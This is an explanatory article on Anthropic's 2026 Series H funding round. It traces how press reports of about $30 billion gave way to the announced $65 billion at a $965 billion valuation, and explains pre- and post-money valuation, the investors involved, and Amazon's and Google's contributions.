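# How Anthropic's Series H grew from a reported $30 billion to $65 billion

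## What was the Series H, and what do pre-money and post-money mean?

The Series H was the funding round in which Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. In mid-May, journalists citing unnamed sources had put the coming round at about $30 billion and the company's value at about $900 billion. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced the final amount and a valuation of $965 billion "post-money", meaning that it includes the newly raised money. The reported $900 billion was "pre-money", meaning that it leaves that money out, so the difference between the two valuations does not measure growth. The size of the round more than doubled in a little over two weeks, though $15 billion of it was money that hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Google) had promised earlier.

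### Anthropic before the round

Anthropic sells access to Claude, charging some customers by subscription and others by usage. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its stock-market listing, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside its stockholders' financial interests.

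Private companies usually raise money in lettered rounds. The usual order is a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on, and rounds from Series C onward count as late-stage, according to a glossary from the staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024). Investors in lettered rounds normally receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary "common" shares lack. Few companies reach a Series H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among those that have.

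Anthropic raised $30 billion in its previous round, the Series G, in February 2026, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the round, five other firms co-led it, and Anthropic named thirty more significant investors. The round also included part of the investments that Microsoft and NVIDIA had announced earlier. The mid-May reports therefore described a second $30 billion round within about three months, at well over twice the February valuation.

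The Series H was Anthropic's last funding round before it went public. The company priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion by a broad count of its shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios.

### From first approach to announcement

Either the company or investors can start a funding round. According to the news site Parameter, investment firms contacted Anthropic first about the Series H, and the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, then gauged interest. Parameter is a weak source for this, but the account is plausible because all four firms that led the Series H had also invested in the Series G, so they had presumably looked at the company's finances recently. During these first conversations, any figure for the size of a round is a guess about demand.

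The company and prospective investors then discuss how much it wants to raise, at what valuation and with what rights for the investors. The investors also do due diligence, checking the company's legal and financial records. The earliest of the mid-May reports, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026), dates from this stage. Published on May 12, it cited people familiar with the matter who described "early talks" over at least $30 billion, so that figure was a minimum. Nobody had yet signed a term sheet, according to The Next Web's account of the same report, *Anthropic in talks to raise $30bn at a $900bn valuation*.

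The term sheet is a short document that sets out the main terms before lawyers write the final contracts. The model version from NVCA (2020), the trade body of the US venture capital industry, has blanks for a pre-money valuation, which fixes the share price, and a post-money valuation. SVB's *Term Sheet*, a bank's template, has separate blanks for the lead investor's money and everyone else's. Signing does not generally oblige anyone to invest. Under the standard form that Startup Starter Pack reproduces, only the later definitive agreements bind the parties. These templates are for far smaller deals, and a round of Anthropic's size will have had its own documents, but the order of events is much the same. The size of the round can still change after the term sheet is signed, and in principle the price can too.

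Lead investors negotiate those terms and usually put in some of the larger sums. A few days after the first report, Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, named four joint leads: Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital. The newspaper's sources expected each to contribute at least $2 billion. If each contributed only that minimum, the total would be $8 billion, a little over a quarter of a $30 billion round, so Anthropic could agree on a price with the leads and still need to raise most of the money. Anthropic was still talking to other investors, and Quartz warned that the terms could change before any announcement.

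Next the company allocates the rest of the round. Some earlier investors may have a claim on part of it, because preferred shares often come with pro-rata rights, which let a holder buy into later rounds to keep its percentage from shrinking. If investors together ask for more than the company meant to sell, it can cut their orders or sell more shares. Selling more shares raises more cash but dilutes the existing owners, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company. A round can grow a great deal at this step without anyone renegotiating the terms agreed with the lead investors.

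At the closing, investors sign the final contracts, pay, and receive their shares. A round can have more than one closing, so a company may keep taking money after the first investors have paid. The sample term sheet in O'Reilly's *Appendix A*, for example, has room for a second closing with its own list of investors and amounts.

The announcement comes last, and the company decides what to count in the headline total, the amount it announces for the round. That total can combine new money with money that investors promised months earlier, as the Series G total did. It can therefore exceed the figure in earlier press reports even if no extra investor has joined, because the reporters' sources were counting only the new money. Anthropic wrote on May 28 that it "has raised" the $65 billion. A day later its law firm, Orrick, wrote in *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation*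 (2026) that Anthropic "has completed" the fundraising, but neither phrase gives the date of the closing.

### The two valuations

The pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is the value afterwards. Two formulas connect them to the amount raised:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + amount raised

new investors' share = amount raised ÷ post-money valuation

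Suppose a company raises $20 million at $80 million pre-money. Its post-money valuation is $100 million, and the new investors own 20% of the company. If the company had 8 million shares before the round, each is worth $10 ($80 million divided by 8 million), and the investors receive 2 million new shares.

Now suppose demand is strong and the company decides to take $40 million. The result depends on whether the two sides hold the pre-money or the post-money valuation fixed.

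| | $20 million raised | $40 million raised, pre-money fixed | $40 million raised, post-money fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $80 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| Price per share | $10.00 | $10.00 | $7.50 |
| New shares | 2 million | 4 million | 5.33 million |
| Post-money valuation | $100 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| New investors' share | 20% | 33.3% | 40% |

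If the pre-money valuation is fixed, raising more money doesn't change the share price, and each extra dollar adds a dollar to the post-money valuation. That increase comes from the added cash and doesn't require anyone to value the business more highly. If the post-money valuation is fixed, each extra dollar raised lowers the share price, which reduces the value of the existing owners' shares.

Leaving out the label "pre-money" or "post-money" leads to errors. In an example from the SEC's glossary, an investor offers $250,000 on a valuation of $1 million. The investor gets 20% of the company if the $1 million is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

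Anthropic's published figures for the Series G are $30 billion raised and a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Subtracting the first from the second gives a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, and dividing the first by the second gives the new investors about 7.9% of the company. Both results are correct only if the whole $30 billion bought new shares in that round at that round's price. They would be wrong if some of the money came in earlier on other terms.

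Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations* cautions that neither valuation is an exact appraisal of what a company owns and owes; both express how much investors will pay for a certain percentage of it. In practice, the valuation is the price of the newest preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the example of a company that sells preferred shares at $0.50 and has 10 million shares of all kinds after the round. Its post-money valuation is $5 million, which equals its $3 million pre-money valuation plus the $2 million it raised. But 4 million of those shares are the founders' common stock, which is generally worth less than the preferred. The $965 billion is likewise based on the price some investors paid for some shares, and nobody had offered that sum for the whole company.

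### Shares, notes and run-rate revenue

Preferred shares are worth more than common shares because they carry extra rights. The main one is usually a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or shuts down, preferred shareholders get their money back before common shareholders receive anything.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares, typically at the next funding round and often at a price fixed or capped in advance. Such notes make "the amount raised" ambiguous because the lender provides the cash before the round but receives the shares in it. For this reason, the standard form from Startup Starter Pack lists new capital and converting notes separately. A pre-money valuation typically includes these notes, according to Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025), but NVCA still advises the parties to state in writing whether it includes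 the converted shares.

The fully diluted share count is the number of shares that would exist if every option, note and similar right were converted into shares. It can be much larger than the basic count, which includes only the shares that people already hold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that Anthropic was worth up to $1.4 trillion fully diluted at $78 a share, the top of the price range it set for its listing in early November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculated a value of about $1.02 trillion at the same price on the basic count. Private rounds normally use the fully diluted count, so anyone comparing the $965 billion with a later stock-market value has to check which count that value uses.

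Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds a month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) quoted that formula in May from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from an unnamed person, and Ehsan found the same method in the company's November filing. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* calls the result "a snapshot annualised, not audited annual revenue". When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than its reported revenue would suggest. Anthropic's reported revenue for July to September 2026 was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion over a year at that pace, while its run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion by Ehsan's calculation. The company put its run rate at $14 billion in February,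 with the Series G, and the figure had passed $47 billion by the time it announced the Series H.

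## What was reported before the round closed?

Until May 28, every public figure for the size of the round came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg, the Financial Times, The New York Times and TechCrunch each had such sources, and most other outlets and newsletters repeated their reports. The four outlets' figures ranged from $30 billion to $50 billion, and the $50 billion figure came first. The unqualified "$30 billion" that circulated in mid-May came partly from one Financial Times report and partly from headlines that left out the words "at least".

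### April: unaccepted offers and a first figure of $50 billion

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (April 15, 2026) reported that investors had made Anthropic several offers for a new round at a valuation of about $800 billion or higher. People familiar with the matter said Anthropic had resisted the offers so far, though one said the company hadn't ruled out raising money in the coming months.

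Two weeks later, on April 29, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Anthropic was now entertaining offers at more than $900 billion. They said it was at a very early stage of considering them and had not yet accepted any. The next day, The Decoder guessed in *Anthropic approaches $1 trillion valuation as revenue grows fivefold* that Anthropic had turned down the earlier offers to hold out for a higher price.

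Bloomberg reported the valuation, and at about the same time TechCrunch gave the first figure for the round's size. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* combined the two reports. By that account, Anthropic was considering offers for about $50 billion at a valuation of $850 billion to $900 billion, and its board would decide in May whether to go ahead. TechCrunch's sources thought this might be Anthropic's last private round before going public.

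*Anthropic eyes a $900B valuation, and wants term sheets in 48 hours* (2026), a May 1 digest from the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, reported that Anthropic was asking investors to commit to allocations within 48 hours, for a round of roughly $50 billion that could close in two weeks. An allocation is the amount an investor is allowed to put in. The headline's "term sheets" is a mistake or at least a loose use of the term, since most investors in a large round never negotiate a term sheet.

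These reports are all second-hand, and the digest and The Next Web may well have drawn on the same TechCrunch report. The 48-hour deadline also seems at odds with Bloomberg's statement two days earlier that Anthropic had accepted nothing, although a company can ask investors how much they want before it settles on terms. The strongest support for the $50 billion figure is that the Financial Times published the same number a week later, citing its own sources.

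### Early May: "up to" $50 billion, then "at least" $30 billion

On Friday, May 8, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was considering raising tens of billions of dollars over the summer to pay for more computing capacity, in a deal that could lift its valuation to nearly $1 trillion, according to a short Reuters summary by Tanna (2026), *Anthropic weighs fundraising for near $1 trillion valuation, FT reports*. MT Newswires' *Anthropic's Potential 2026 Summer Fund Raise* (2026) adds that the newspaper had spoken to five people with knowledge of the matter, and that the interested investors included Dragoneer, General Catalyst and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Of those three firms, only Dragoneer went on to lead the round.

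The Decoder updated its April article the same day with more exact figures from the newspaper, which reported that the round would raise up to $50 billion at a valuation of roughly $900 billion and would probably close within two months. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was running the talks and had not settled the terms. "Roughly $900 billion" and "nearly $1 trillion" may describe the same valuation before and after the new money, since adding $50 billion to $900 billion gives $950 billion.

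Four days later, Bloomberg published the report behind most of the $30 billion headlines. In the version Bloomberg Law carried on May 12, sources described early talks to raise "at least $30 billion" at a valuation of more than $900 billion, not including the investment. One person expected the round to close as soon as the end of the month. The deal was not final, and there was no term sheet.

The New York Times reported a wider range, according to Hoodline's *San Francisco AI Darling Flirts With Trillion Dollar Valuation* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had been sounding out investors about raising $30 billion to $50 billion, which could value it at $950 billion post-money. They too stressed that the talks were preliminary. Hoodline is a local news site that uses AI to help write its articles, so it is not a reliable source for the newspaper's exact wording, but the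 numbers fit the other reports. Bloomberg gave the same minimum, the Financial Times gave the same maximum, and subtracting $50 billion from $950 billion leaves the $900 billion that both had reported.

### Mid-May: agreed terms for $30 billion

On May 14 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Anthropic had agreed the terms of a $30 billion round at a $900 billion valuation. Agreed terms normally mean a term sheet, so the talks had advanced considerably since Bloomberg's report two days earlier. According to Quartz's account of the story, investors had begun approaching Anthropic in April, and Rao had been talking to potential participants for only two weeks. That puts the start of serious talks around the end of April, when TechCrunch published its $50 billion figure.

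This is the only original report that gave $30 billion without "at least", "more than" or a range, but it did say that the list of other investors was still incomplete and that the terms could change.

The Information may have learned the names of the four lead investors independently. *Anthropic Picks Co-Leads for $30B Funding Round*, an obscure web page, attributes the same four names to The Information, which got them from one person with knowledge of the discussions. The page is only weak evidence that a second newsroom had the story, because it is carelessly written. It explains a pre-money valuation by saying the deal would bring in $30 billion "before money changes hands", which makes no sense.

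Transformer, a weekly briefing on AI policy, also carried the figure in mid-May. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions in one line of its opening summary that Anthropic is "reportedly" set to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. The word "reportedly" signals that the reporting was someone else's, and the line mentions no sources of Transformer's own, so it shouldn't count as a third confirmation alongside Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

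### May 22: more than $30 billion

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $900 Billion Valuation as Quarterly Revenue Doubles* dates another Bloomberg report on the round to Friday, May 22. The Edge Singapore published the full text a day later as *Anthropic to close over US$30 bil round as soon as next week*, by Mascarenhas, Torrence and Ghaffary. Their sources said that the round "may top" $30 billion, at a valuation above $900 billion, and could close as soon as the following week. Total investments were above the $30 billion "that Anthropic had been targeting", but the company was still finalising the commitments, and the terms could change.

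Press reports had now described the $30 billion figure in three different ways in ten days. On May 12 Bloomberg's sources gave it as a minimum, and on May 14 the Financial Times gave it as the agreed size. On May 22 Bloomberg reported that it was a target investors had already exceeded, but did not say by how much. A reader could reasonably have expected a total of $32 billion or $35 billion, and nothing in the article pointed to $65 billion six days later.

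Mascarenhas and colleagues also named two existing investors that planned to join the round, General Catalyst and Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Founders Fund is not among the significant investors that Anthropic named on May 28. That list is incomplete, so the firm may have invested without being named, or it may have dropped out in the final week. Founders Fund declined to comment to Bloomberg.

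The table sets out the reports in order. The valuations exclude the new money, or come without a label, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Size | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Bloomberg | no figure | about $800 billion or higher | offers resisted so far |
| April 29 | Bloomberg | no figure | more than $900 billion | very early, no offer accepted |
| Late April | TechCrunch, via The Next Web | about $50 billion | $850–900 billion | board decision due in May |
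| May 8 | Financial Times, via The Decoder | up to $50 billion | roughly $900 billion | talks under way, terms not final |
| May 12 | Bloomberg, via Bloomberg Law | at least $30 billion | more than $900 billion | early talks, no term sheet |
| By May 13 | New York Times, via Hoodline | $30–50 billion | $950 billion including new money | preliminary, no term sheet |
| May 14 | Financial Times, via Quartz | $30 billion | $900 billion | terms agreed, more investors sought |
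| May 22 | Bloomberg, by Mascarenhas and colleagues | may top $30 billion | above $900 billion | finalising commitments |
| May 28 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion including new money | announced |

The mid-May reports were accurate on most points other than the size. The four firms named by the Financial Times led the round, Anthropic announced it before the end of the month as Bloomberg's source had expected, and the $965 billion valuation minus the $65 billion raised equals the reported $900 billion. A plausible reason the reports missed the size is that the sources knew the terms agreed with the lead investors, while few people outside Anthropic could see how much everyone else was offering. None of the reports identifies the sources as company staff, investors or advisers, so this is a guess.

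### How much did the lead investors put in?

On May 14, the Financial Times's sources expected the four lead investors, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia and Altimeter, to contribute at least $2 billion each. On May 22, Bloomberg's sources put the figure at roughly $2 billion each. After the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said each of the four had put in more than $2 billion. Sequoia declined to comment and the other three did not respond, so the figure still rests on unnamed sources.

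If the four firms invested $2 billion each, their combined $8 billion would be about 12% of $65 billion. They may have invested more, since the reported figure was "more than $2 billion" each and Dragoneer had put nearly $3 billion into OpenAI the year before, according to Quartz. But even at $3 billion each, their total would be $12 billion, less than a fifth of the round. Unless the lead investors put in far more than the sources described, most of the difference between $30 billion and $65 billion came from other investors.

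### Did the round really start at $30 billion?

In reports from April and early May, the size of the round starts at about $50 billion, falls to $30 billion and then rises again. The usual summary, that a $30 billion round grew to $65 billion, leaves out the earlier $50 billion figure.

Anthropic may have considered raising $50 billion, settled on $30 billion with the lead investors, and then increased the amount when the orders came in. The Financial Times's two reports fit this explanation, since the first said "up to $50 billion" and the second, six days later, said $30 billion. Bloomberg's description of $30 billion as the target also fits.

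The plan may instead have been a range, with different reporters hearing about different ends of it. "At least $30 billion", "up to $50 billion" and "between $30 billion and $50 billion" can all be true at once, and all three descriptions came out within five days. The newspaper also had five sources for its first report and two for its second. Two people close to the deal with the lead investors might well have given the lowest sum that all sides had accepted.

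The range seems the better explanation for the reports up to May 13. It doesn't explain the second half of the month as well, when both the Financial Times and Bloomberg treated $30 billion as the plan. Either way, $30 billion was never the only figure reported, and the more detailed reports gave readers reason to think the round could be much larger.

The reports also disagreed on whether the round would include Amazon and Google, which had both recently promised Anthropic money. Kumar (2026), in *Anthropic May Raise $30 Billion At Valuation $900 Billion Ahead Of IPO*, wrote on May 13 that Anthropic was discussing participation with both companies. The Financial Times's sources did not expect large technology companies to join. On May 22, Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the two would take part. Bloomberg later reported that Google had contributed several billion dollars under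 a commitment it had announced earlier.

The $65 billion total includes $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed. If the Financial Times's sources left such money out of their $30 billion, their figure should be compared with only the $50 billion of new money. TechCrunch's sources also gave a figure of $50 billion in late April, but the match may be a coincidence, since no report shows that Anthropic was aiming for $50 billion of new money throughout. The total is more than twice the $30 billion people expected, but the increase is less surprising if only new money is counted, because the press had already reported $50 billion as the top of the early range.

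### How "at least" disappeared

Bloomberg's article of May 12 gave the figures as "at least $30 billion" and "more than $900 billion" in its opening sentences, but its headline dropped both qualifiers. Many people saw only the headline, and other outlets copied it. The next day, Kumar kept "at least" in the body of his article but left it out of the headline. Bloomberg had written that this "could be" Anthropic's largest round yet, and Kumar wrote that it would be, although a round of exactly $30 billion would only have equalled the one in February.

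On May 18, the newsletter *Weekly Download #50* (Chandra, 2026) reported that Anthropic had "closed" $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. Earlier reports had described talks to raise at least $30 billion. Bloomberg reported on May 22 that the company was still finalising the commitments, and the round was not announced until May 28.

Some headlines also dropped qualifications from Bloomberg's second report. The Edge Singapore kept "over" in its headline, but Ranasinghe (2026), in *Anthropic To Close $30Bn Funding Round Next Week*, left it out and changed "as soon as next week" to "next week". The article's text kept both qualifications. On May 26, Meyer (2026), in *AI Industry Daily*, put "$30B round" in the headline, although the summary below it began with "more than $30 billion".

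In the May 31 issue, three days after Anthropic announced the $65 billion round, Meyer still wrote that Anthropic "closes $30B round" and called it the company's second round of that size in 14 weeks. The item cites CNBC and looks like a late summary of a report from before the announcement. Someone who searched for the round afterwards could easily find that page and conclude that Anthropic had raised $30 billion and then, separately, $65 billion.

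The Financial Times gave the number as "$30 billion" without a qualifier on May 14, at least in Quartz's account, so Transformer and others who wrote the same after that date may have repeated their source faithfully. Some of the carelessness about the figure probably arose because nearly all of the coverage compared Anthropic with OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion in March. For that comparison, it hardly mattered whether the round was $30 billion or $50 billion.

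No report from before May 28 seems to have given the $65 billion figure. The highest figure in any of them is $50 billion. eWeek's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup After $965B Valuation Surge* (2026) gives $65 billion and is dated May 27, but it refers to an announcement on Thursday, which was May 28, so its date must be wrong.

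## Where did the $65 billion come from?

Anthropic named 31 investors besides Amazon in its announcement but gave only two sums: $15 billion from hyperscalers, including $5 billion from Amazon. That leaves $50 billion, about 77% of the total, from other investors. The sums reported for the four lead investors come from unnamed sources, and there is no public breakdown of the rest of the $50 billion.

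| Group | Investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investors | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | reportedly more than $2 billion each |
| Co-leads | Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ, XN | undisclosed |
| Other significant investors | AMP PBC, Baillie Gifford, Blackstone, Brookfield, D.E. Shaw Ventures, DST Global, Fidelity, General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Jane Street, Lightspeed, MGX, NTTVC, NX1 Capital, Situational Awareness, two T. Rowe Price companies, Temasek | undisclosed |
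| Chip suppliers | Micron, Samsung, SK hynix | undisclosed |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon, and one or more that Anthropic did not name | $15 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon |

### The $50 billion from other investors

Several of these firms had led Anthropic's earlier rounds. GIC and Coatue, which led the Series G, co-led the Series H, as did ICONIQ. ICONIQ had also led the Series F in September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion post-money valuation. Lightspeed, which led the $3.5 billion Series E in March 2025, is listed among the other significant investors. The Series H was more than 18 times as large as the Series E.

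The list also includes large fund managers such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group, which mostly buy shares in listed companies, and state-backed investors from Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Such investors can invest very large sums, which helps explain how a private round could reach this size.

The lead investors' reported minimum was $2 billion each, or $8 billion in total. That is 16% of the $50 billion that came from outside the hyperscalers, compared with 27% of the $30 billion round described in mid-May. The amounts they finally invested are not known.

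If the leads put in only $8 billion, the other investors supplied $42 billion. Divided equally among the 27 other named investors outside the hyperscaler group, that is almost $1.6 billion each, surprisingly close to the leads' minimum of $2 billion each. Either the leads put in well over their minimum, some co-leads put in as much as the leads, or investors that Anthropic didn't name supplied a good part of the money.

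Micron, Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. Anthropic described them as "strategic infrastructure partners" joining the other investors. They don't run large public clouds, so their money counts toward the $50 billion rather than the hyperscalers' $15 billion. They have a commercial interest in Anthropic's growth even when it rents servers containing their chips rather than buying from them directly.

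### Amazon paid $5 billion twice

On April 20, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing CNBC, describes the later money as tied to commercial milestones. Under the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

Amazon's first $5 billion bought Series G preferred shares, according to its quarterly filings, which are quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic had sold Series G shares in February at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. If Amazon paid the February price, it bought in at well under half the valuation other investors were offering by the end of April.

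The $20 billion was the most Anthropic could draw over time from a financing facility, and none of it was available at the start. Portions become available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic issues convertible notes to Amazon in return. After a stock-market listing, Anthropic can issue common shares instead, up to a limit on Amazon's ownership.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts that limit at 12%. But in November, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing (*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, EconoTimes, 2026). The limit may restrict only further purchases, or it may use a different share count.

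Amazon also had an option to buy shares in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and it used this in the Series H. In its filing for April to June, Amazon reported investing $5 billion in Series H preferred shares, "which reduced the amount available under the facility to $15.0 billion". Amazon therefore made two $5 billion investments that quarter, one in Series G shares and one in Series H shares.

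Amazon's $5 billion in the Series H is easy to confuse with the $5 billion it had announced in April. Roytburg identified them as the same money on the day the Series H was announced, but Amazon's filing, published two months later, shows that the Series H money came out of the further $20 billion.

The filing also suggests that "previously committed" is a loose description. In April, Amazon had agreed to make up to $20 billion available under certain conditions. It had a right to join later rounds but had not promised to buy $5 billion of Series H shares. Anthropic could fairly say the money came from an earlier agreement, but Amazon still had to decide to invest it in this round.

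Amazon had now invested $18 billion in total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks this down into $8 billion of convertible notes bought between 2023 and 2025, $5 billion of Series G shares and $5 billion of Series H shares. If Anthropic draws the remaining $15 billion, Amazon's total will reach $33 billion.

### Google's $10 billion and the further $30 billion

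Google's commitment became public in April, but its parent company, Alphabet, had already included it in its accounts for the end of March. In its first-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported a "future private investment" consisting of a $10 billion capital commitment and $30 billion of later funding that depended on operational and financial milestones through 2030.

Alphabet did not name the company receiving the money, but it is almost certainly Anthropic, because the amounts match those that other sources give for Google's deal with Anthropic. The deal was unusually large even for Alphabet. Its future funding commitments to companies and projects in the same accounting category rose from $1.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $40.7 billion three months later, almost all of it from this investment.

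The $30 billion would arrive in instalments, as loans or share purchases. Alphabet described its position as a right to take part in future funding if the milestones are met, and put no material value on that right at the end of March. Rijo, who read the contracts attached to Anthropic's October filing, found that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets and the capacity levels that Amazon's money depends on.

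The valuation for the $10 billion has weaker support. According to anthropic-stock.pages.dev, an unofficial page for people hoping to buy Anthropic shares, Google invested the money immediately at a $350 billion valuation. The page is a poor source, but its figure matches the Series G's pre-money valuation, so Google may have received the February price, as Amazon probably did. The $30 billion has no published valuation.

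*Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by July, Google had invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $30 billion more. These totals suggest Google had paid the full $10 billion by then, on top of about $3.3 billion from earlier years.

### Who supplied the other $10 billion?

Anthropic's announcement named only one hyperscaler, Amazon. AllMind checked public filings and company statements up to September 6 and could not determine who supplied the remaining $10 billion. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have clarified this since.

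The best evidence of Google's contribution is Bloomberg's report, after the announcement, that the company had put in several billion dollars under an earlier commitment. That could mean $10 billion, though "several billion" would be an unusual way to describe that amount.

Microsoft is the other candidate. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and NVIDIA promised up to $10 billion. Part of their combined money went into the Series G, and some of the rest could have gone into the Series H. But NVIDIA mainly sells chips and would not normally count as a hyperscaler, and Microsoft's entire promise would cover at most half of the missing $10 billion. At least $5 billion must therefore have come from another company, and Google is the only one known to have promised Anthropic that much. This argument fails only if another cloud company had secretly made a large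 commitment, or if Anthropic was using "hyperscalers" loosely enough to include NVIDIA.

So Google probably supplied between $5 billion and $10 billion. The simplest explanation is that it supplied the full $10 billion, because that equals its unconditional commitment and requires no contribution from Microsoft.

It is less clear which of Google's promises the money came from. Google may have invested twice, as Amazon did, first at the February price and then in the Series H out of its conditional funding. But then its total by July should have been higher than the $13.3 billion that Roytburg gives, and less than $30 billion of the conditional funding should have remained. Anthropic may instead have counted Google's original $10 billion in the Series H. That fits Roytburg's totals better, but if Google paid the February price, its $10 billion bought more than twice as many shares as it would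 have at the Series H price.

A third $10 billion figure appears in Anthropic's October filing. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price when Anthropic went public, and any purchase would reduce the funding still available under a linked agreement. EconoTimes notes that the filing recorded the option but no purchase. The option concerns the stock-market listing, so it cannot explain money that Anthropic counted in May.

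The table separates what the two companies had paid by the middle of 2026 from what still depended on conditions.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before the 2026 agreements | $8 billion | about $3.3 billion, from Roytburg's total |
| First payment under the 2026 agreement | $5 billion for Series G shares | $10 billion, reportedly at a $350 billion valuation |
| Counted in the Series H | $5 billion, paid from the $20 billion facility | unconfirmed, probably $5–10 billion and possibly the same money as in the row above |
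| Still conditional after the Series H | $15 billion | up to $30 billion |
| Main condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets operational and financial milestones, including revenue targets |

If Roytburg's figure for Google is right, about $45 billion of what the two companies promised was therefore still conditional and should not be counted in the $65 billion.

### Does the cloud companies' money just go in a circle?

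Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A common objection to such deals is that the investor is partly paying for its own future sales. Roytburg describes a loop in which Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, Anthropic's valuation rises, and Google records the rise as profit.

Alphabet and Amazon both recorded large gains on their investments in Anthropic. Alphabet earned $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and gains on its shareholdings accounted for $77.1 billion of that after tax. Most of the gains came from Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, though Alphabet did not separate the two. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its normal operations, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. That was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from running its businesses in the same quarter.

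These gains were mostly on paper. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion because other investors had paid more for newer ones. In April, after a smaller increase in Anthropic's valuation lifted Alphabet's first-quarter profit, the tax and accounting consultant Robert Willens had already told Fortune it was interesting that such investors could "control or influence the value of one of their own assets".

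Amazon and Google had less influence over the Series H price than that suggests. Four investment firms led the round, none of them a cloud company, and investors other than the hyperscalers put in $50 billion. The four firms already owned Anthropic shares, which a higher price would make more valuable. But they were also buying new shares at that price, so overpaying would have cost them money.

Amazon's $5 billion investment is real money even if Anthropic later spends some of it at AWS, because the investment and the purchases are separate transactions. Amazon paid cash for Series H shares, which can lose value. Anthropic could spend that cash on salaries, research or another company's computers.

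Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money by the time it filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, so customers' payments were covering the company's costs in that period, including its cloud bills.

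Some of those customers pay through the same cloud companies. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through a provider such as AWS, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes. These sales tie the companies' finances more closely together, but the money comes from the businesses using Claude rather than from the cloud companies.

The loop could become more important later. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, more than 12 times the Series H. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon alone between May 2026 and April 2036. Even if Amazon eventually invests its full $33 billion, that would cover at most 30% of the bill. The rest would have to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

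The objection applies more strongly to Amazon's remaining $15 billion than to the Series H money. Anthropic can draw the $15 billion only as Amazon delivers more computing capacity, so the contracts link the funding directly to the service Amazon sells.

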